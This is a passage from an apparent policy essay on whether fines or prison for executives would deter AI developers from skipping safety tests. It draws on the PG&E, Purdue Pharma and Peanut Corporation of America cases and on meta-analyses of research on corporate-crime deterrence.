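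Suppose an honest executive who runs every test still faces a 1% chance of wrongful conviction. With the $150 million penalty from the earlier example, the expected loss is $1.5 million. An executive who would gain only $1 million from releasing a model would refuse to release it, even if it were worth hundreds of millions of dollars to its users. The firm could offer higher pay or insure the executive against a wrongful fine, but nobody could serve a prison sentence in the executive's place.

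Excessive caution could cost far more than the prisons. In the testing example, going from four weeks of tests to eight wastes about $1.7 billion. If the threat of prison made every developer test for eight weeks, it would save $8 billion for each developer that would otherwise have skipped the tests. The threat would then be worthwhile only if more than about a fifth of developers would have skipped them.

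The state could reduce this waste by listing exactly which tests are required and jailing only executives who knew that their company had not run them. An honest executive could then be fairly sure of staying out of prison after four weeks of testing. But a reckless executive could run the listed tests, ignore a danger that was not on the list and be just as safe from prosecution.

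## Checking the theory against firms and executives who were punished

American courts have dealt with companies that ran out of money or whose fines were capped by statute. Three of these cases show how closely real punishments follow the fines-first rule.

| | Pacific Gas and Electric | Purdue Pharma | Peanut Corporation of America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 84 deaths and a town destroyed | Part of the opioid epidemic, with no agreed total | Nine deaths, about 22,000 illnesses, $100–200 million in business losses |
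| Criminal fine | About $3.5 million, the legal maximum | $3.544 billion, plus $2 billion in forfeiture | None announced |
| Money for victims and creditors | $13.96 billion, for this and earlier fires | About $7.4 billion, from the company and its owners | Company liquidated |
| Prison | Nobody | Nobody | 28, 20 and 5 years |

### Pacific Gas and Electric

On November 8, 2018, a worn hook snapped on a transmission tower belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. Sparks from the power line fell on dry grass and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E agreed to plead guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. PG&E's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, put the maximum fine at about $3.5 million, plus $500,000 for the cost of the investigation.

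The fine was small because California law allows at most $10,000 per manslaughter count against a company, as Fortune (2020) reported. Even including state fees, which made up most of the total, PG&E paid about $42,000 per death. At the Department of Transportation's current value per life, the 84 deaths come to about $1.2 billion, about 340 times what PG&E paid. The judge said a human convicted of the same crimes would have faced 90 years in prison, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Imposes Maximum Penalty on PG&E for 2018 Camp Fire*.

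Civil claims cost PG&E far more. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and settled claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires through that process for $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion for victims, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*. The Fire Victim Trust (2026), which also covers a 2015 fire, had awarded $19.57 billion by the end of October 2026 and paid $13.96 billion, at a final rate of 71.25 cents on the dollar. Some of its money came from selling PG&E shares, the last of them in December 2023. This was close to Coffee's equity fine, since the victims' trust received part of the company while it kept running.

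Nobody went to prison while PG&E still had money, which is consistent with the fines-first rule. But the legislature's cap on the fine kept the court from taking more of that money. Victims did not receive $5.6 billion of their awards, and PG&E left bankruptcy under a plan it had drawn up with some of its shareholders.

The district attorney, Michael Ramsey, told the court he had not charged any executives because California law required proof that they personally knew of the crime. He said committees had set the inspection policies, many of the important decisions dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and no employee had recorded that the hook was unsafe. Former directors and officers settled a civil suit for $117 million, but their insurance paid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former PG&E Officers Settle Fire Victims' Suit for $117 Million* (2022).

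Ramsey then read PG&E's executives a warning modelled on one that California courts give drunk drivers. If such a driver later kills someone, prosecutors can use the warning to show that the driver knew the danger. A regulator could similarly send each AI executive a written description of the risks of skipping a test. This would cost little and make a guilty mind easier to prove.

PG&E's abandoned repair is harder for the theory to explain. In 2007, a PG&E engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the line, warning that it was about to fail. PG&E set aside $200,000 and then dropped the work in 2009, according to the grand jury report that KQED describes. If the $3.5 million fine had been the only threat, the repair would have paid for itself only by cutting the chance of a disaster that led to the fine by at least 23 percentage points. With $13.5 billion in victims' claims at stake,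 a cut of 0.006 points would have been enough, and with even a tenth of those claims at stake, a cut of 0.06 points.

The repair might not have included the hook that broke, and the danger looks clearer in hindsight. Still, PG&E seems to have had ample financial reason to fix the line and didn't. Its managers may have underestimated the risk, or cared more about that year's budget than about a fire that might happen after they had left. Larger penalties on the company would not solve either problem. This partly supports Coffee's view that the state should focus on the people who make the decisions.

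### Purdue Pharma

According to OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026), Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, admitted that it had no effective programme to keep its drugs off the black market, although it had told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it did. It also admitted paying doctors, through a speakers' programme, to prescribe its drugs.

On April 28, 2026, a federal judge ordered Purdue to pay a fine of $3.544 billion and forfeit another $2 billion. The Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* describes the harm as "countless lives" lost and gives no total.

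The federal government will directly collect little of the $5.5 billion in Purdue Pharma's plea deal. It agreed to accept $225 million in cash for the forfeiture and count payments to other claimants towards the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge*. The fine became part of the bankruptcy. HMP Global Learning Network, a health publisher, reports that a wider settlement will resolve much of the total instead.

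That settlement took effect on May 1, 2026. Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on the bankruptcy, reports in *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* that it provides about $7.4 billion in cash for creditors. People with personal injury claims receive $865 million of it. A new company with a public mission replaces Purdue and will direct its proceeds to opioid relief. At the Department of Transportation's value per life, $7.4 billion would cover about 520 deaths.

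Purdue's owners lost the whole company even though its $3.5 billion fine went uncollected. A larger fine would have taken nothing more from the company, so the uncollected fine does not by itself show that deterrence failed.

The settlement also collected more than Purdue had. The company's owners, the Sackler family, agreed to contribute their own money, starting with $1.5 billion alongside about $900 million from Purdue, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). Limited liability normally protects owners from a company's debts, but states had also sued members of the family directly. Similar claims could raise the wealth ceiling considerably for an AI developer with rich founders, if the founders' own conduct gave victims or the state grounds to sue.

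Although the company had run out of money, the sentence punished no individuals. This is common when companies negotiate with prosecutors. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public attitudes to white-collar crime, cites research finding that only 27% of leniency agreements with companies are accompanied by prosecutions of individuals.

The penalty also came late. Purdue committed the crimes between 2007 and 2017, pleaded guilty in 2020 and received its sentence in 2026. A dollar of penalty in 2026 is worth about 42 cents in 2017 and 16 cents in 2007 to someone who discounts future losses at 10% a year.

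### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products to food manufacturers. Its managers falsely certified some shipments as free of salmonella when nobody had tested the food or tests had found the bacteria. In 2009, more than 700 people in 46 states had confirmed infections. Federal health officials estimated that the true number was above 22,000, including nine deaths, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*.

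The court held the company's former president, Stewart Parnell, accountable for between $100 million and $200 million in losses to businesses. The nine deaths add about $128 million at the current value per life. The general federal rule allows a fine of up to twice the loss, so the maximum could in principle have been at least $200 million. But the recall had already forced the company into liquidation, as Daily Sabah's *Former peanut CEO sentenced to 28 years* (2015) reported.

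In September 2015, a judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, a food broker, received 20 years, and Mary Wilkerson, the quality assurance manager, received five. KQED's *Peanut Exec Gets 28 Years In Prison For Deadly Salmonella Outbreak* called these by far the harshest American sentences over an outbreak of foodborne illness.

Of the three cases, this one is closest to the order in the theory, because prison came after the company's money had run out. It doesn't fully match, since the Justice Department announced no fines on the Parnells themselves and said only that the judge would decide on restitution later.

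The three prison sentences total 53 years. At the average federal cost for 2024, serving them in full would cost the public about $2.5 million, not counting what the prisoners lose. Preventing one death elsewhere in the food industry would be worth more than five times that. But much shorter sentences might have deterred nearly as well. For someone who discounts future losses at 10% a year, 28 years in prison is only about one and a half times as bad as 10 years.

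Who went to prison in these cases seems to have depended more on what prosecutors could prove about particular people than on whether the company ran out of money. Purdue gave up everything it had, and nobody was jailed. Parnell ran a small company, and the false certificates showed what he and his colleagues were doing. PG&E had about 23,000 employees and decades of committee decisions. Purdue admitted lying to a regulator, but a company can admit that without a jury deciding which executive knew. A large AI developer would probably look more like PG&E or Purdue than like Parnell's peanut company, unless the law made a named executive sign for each test.

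### Why three cases can't measure deterrence

All three cases began with a disaster, so they leave out companies that avoided one because the threat of punishment made them more careful. Suppose the threat of prison stopped 99 out of 100 food executives from shipping contaminated products. Court records would show only the one who shipped them anyway, and a reader might conclude that prison doesn't deter.

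It is easy to make that mistake with PG&E. A jury had convicted it in 2016 over a gas explosion that killed eight people, and it was still on probation when the Camp Fire started. The conviction didn't prevent the fire, but the hook had been wearing out for decades, and nobody knows how PG&E would have maintained its other equipment without the conviction. After the Camp Fire, PG&E spent more than $1 billion trimming trees near its lines under a judge's orders, but by the end of 2025 it had paid $3.3 billion over fires in 2019, 2021 and 2022. Without the trimming, there might have been more fires or about the same number.

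A senior Justice Department official said that the sentences in the peanut case sent "a powerful message" to the food industry. That was a hope that the sentences would deter others, not evidence that they did. Testing for deterrence would require comparing the change in food safety after the sentences with the change over the same period in a similar industry where penalties stayed the same.

### The systematic review

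*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews the research available by 2011 on whether laws, punishments and inspections reduce corporate crime, which it defines to include civil and regulatory violations as well as crimes. It identified 265 eligible studies, but many lacked the data needed to calculate an effect. The abstract counts 106 studies, and an appendix lists 159 separate effects.

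Averaging similar studies gave 25 mean effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of them concerned punishment alone. The table shows the averages for punishment. A positive number means less offending where punishment was more likely or more severe.

| Who the studies covered | Design | Effects averaged | Mean effect | 95% confidence interval |
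|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Correlations at one time | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Individuals | Differences between groups at one time | 6 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Individuals | Differences between groups over time | 2 | 0.03 | −0.46 to 0.52 |
| Companies | Correlations at one time | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Companies | Differences between groups at one time | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
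| Companies | Correlations over time | 2 | −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.01 |

Every interval includes zero. The effects are also small. A correlation of 0.08 means that differences in punishment account for less than 1% of the differences in offending. But the widest intervals are compatible with large effects in either direction, so the results don't show that punishment is ineffective.

A more basic problem is that the review put fines, prosecutions, guilty verdicts and jail sentences in a single category, so its averages can't show whether prison adds anything to a fine.

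Studies of regulatory policy, which includes inspections and agency budgets, gave conflicting results. Eight comparisons between groups of companies gave a large and significant average effect of 0.87, but individual effects ranged from −0.46 to 3.76. Eighteen correlations averaged −0.06, meaning slightly more offending where there was more regulation. Simpson and colleagues suggest that heavy regulation may provoke some firms into defiance, but they call this conjecture. A simpler explanation is that agencies send inspectors to the worst companies, and the inspectors then find more violations.

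Combined approaches, such as inspections and the threat of prosecution, gave the most consistent results. The average effect was significant for both individuals (0.10) and companies (0.11). All of those studies compared people or companies at a single point in time, so other differences between places that used several methods and places that didn't could explain the results.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), a follow-up that used 80 effects from 58 studies, found much the same. Regulatory policy was the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combined approaches deterred consistently. John Braithwaite, a criminologist who has studied business regulation for decades, called the work diligent and the meta-analysis "tricky" in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016). Three of the original team published a plan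 for an updated review in 2020.

These findings give some support to spending on detection as well as penalties, but none to the idea that a state could cut inspections and rely on heavy fines or long sentences instead.

### What companies did and what people said

Some studies in the review measured violations, pollution or injuries, while others asked people whether they would break the law in an imagined situation. Studies using people's own reports generally found more deterrence than those using official records. Simpson and colleagues also found more deterrence in non-experimental studies than in experiments, and in older studies than in newer ones.

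Self-reports could exaggerate deterrence because people risk nothing by telling a researcher that prison would stop them. Official records could hide deterrence because they include only the violations that officials discover. If an agency doubles its inspections, recorded violations may rise even while actual violations fall.

One study in the review comes close to testing whether offenders calculate as economic theory assumes. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai (1991) asked the heads of Australian nursing homes how likely and how severe they thought punishment would be, and compared their answers with how well each home complied with the law. The appendix gives an effect of 0.06, with an interval that includes zero.

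Studies of pollution give better evidence that fines can work. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) estimated that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut water pollution violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came at other mills, presumably because their managers had learned that the regulator was serious. The study detected no effect from warnings and other non-monetary penalties.

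Wayne Gray and John Scholz (1993) followed American factories over time and estimated that injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. The review's appendix lists their study with an effect of −0.18, which would suggest that punishment made workplaces more dangerous. That simple correlation is misleading because inspectors tend to visit and fine dangerous factories.

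David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) later avoided the problem by studying inspections that California's safety agency had assigned at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. This is strong evidence about actual harm, but it measures the whole effect of an inspection, not just the part due to fines. It also provides little evidence about laws that punish companies or managers for workplace deaths, because deaths are too rare at any one workplace for a study of this size to measure.

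The antitrust evidence is mixed. In a laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, participants could form price-fixing cartels, and the review records a significant deterrent effect of 0.43. However, a laboratory experiment on managerial fraud by David Bruner and colleagues has an effect of −0.31. For real cartels, Yuliya Bolotova (2006) found a significant effect of 0.49 for antitrust laws but no significant effect for punishment. John Connor's 2003 study of international cartels has a large negative effect for punishment. Authorities may have punished the most damaging cartels most heavily, which would produce that result even if the punishments deterred others.

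Only a few studies isolate the effect of prison. David Weisburd, Elin Waring and Ellen Chayet compared white-collar offenders who went to prison with similar offenders who didn't. The appendix lists effects of −0.05 and −0.19 from two of their papers. Neither is statistically significant, so there is no evidence here that prison made the offenders less likely to commit another crime. The comparison doesn't test the main economic argument for prison, that the threat of it deters people who have never been there.

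### From frequent violations to a rare catastrophe

Environmental violations accounted for 47.8% of the effects in the 2014 review, financial violations for 30.2%, workplace safety violations for 6.9% and consumer safety violations for 0.6%. Most of the evidence therefore concerns offences that many companies commit often, and very little concerns conduct that kills people.

Companies can learn from penalties when offences are frequent. A paper mill's manager hears that the state has fined another mill, revises their estimate of the risk and fixes the equipment. An AI developer has no earlier catastrophes to learn from, but it could learn how often a regulator checks safety tests and what happens to developers that skip them. The evidence from pollution and workplace safety therefore applies much better to act-based penalties than to penalties imposed after a disaster.

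Researchers could also measure whether act-based penalties work by counting how many developers run the required tests. They could not judge penalties for catastrophes this way, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose the threat of prison halved the chance that a release causes a catastrophe, from 0.1% to 0.05%. After 20,000 releases with the threat and 20,000 without it, researchers would expect 10 catastrophes in the first group and 20 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

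Even with good data on skipped tests, researchers would have to assume that running the tests makes a catastrophe less likely. PG&E did inspect its transmission lines, but the grand jury found that the inspections were hasty and the inspectors unqualified. A developer could likewise complete every required test and learn nothing about the danger.

In *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, the sociologist Peter Yeager (2016) argues that companies respond less to legal threats than the standard model of deterrence predicts, partly because large organisations are so complicated. He adds that the full cost of offences such as deadly industrial accidents is hard to measure. His first point is a reason to be cautious about the calculations for a single decision-maker, because a decision to release an AI model may pass through many teams.

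But most of the penalties that researchers have studied were small compared with what the companies owned. Simpson and colleagues note that offenders usually face a low risk of detection and mild punishment, and that fines are often smaller than the harm. The weak effects of these penalties don't show what would happen if a developer had a 50% chance of losing $100 billion for skipping a test, or if its chief executive had the same chance of going to prison.
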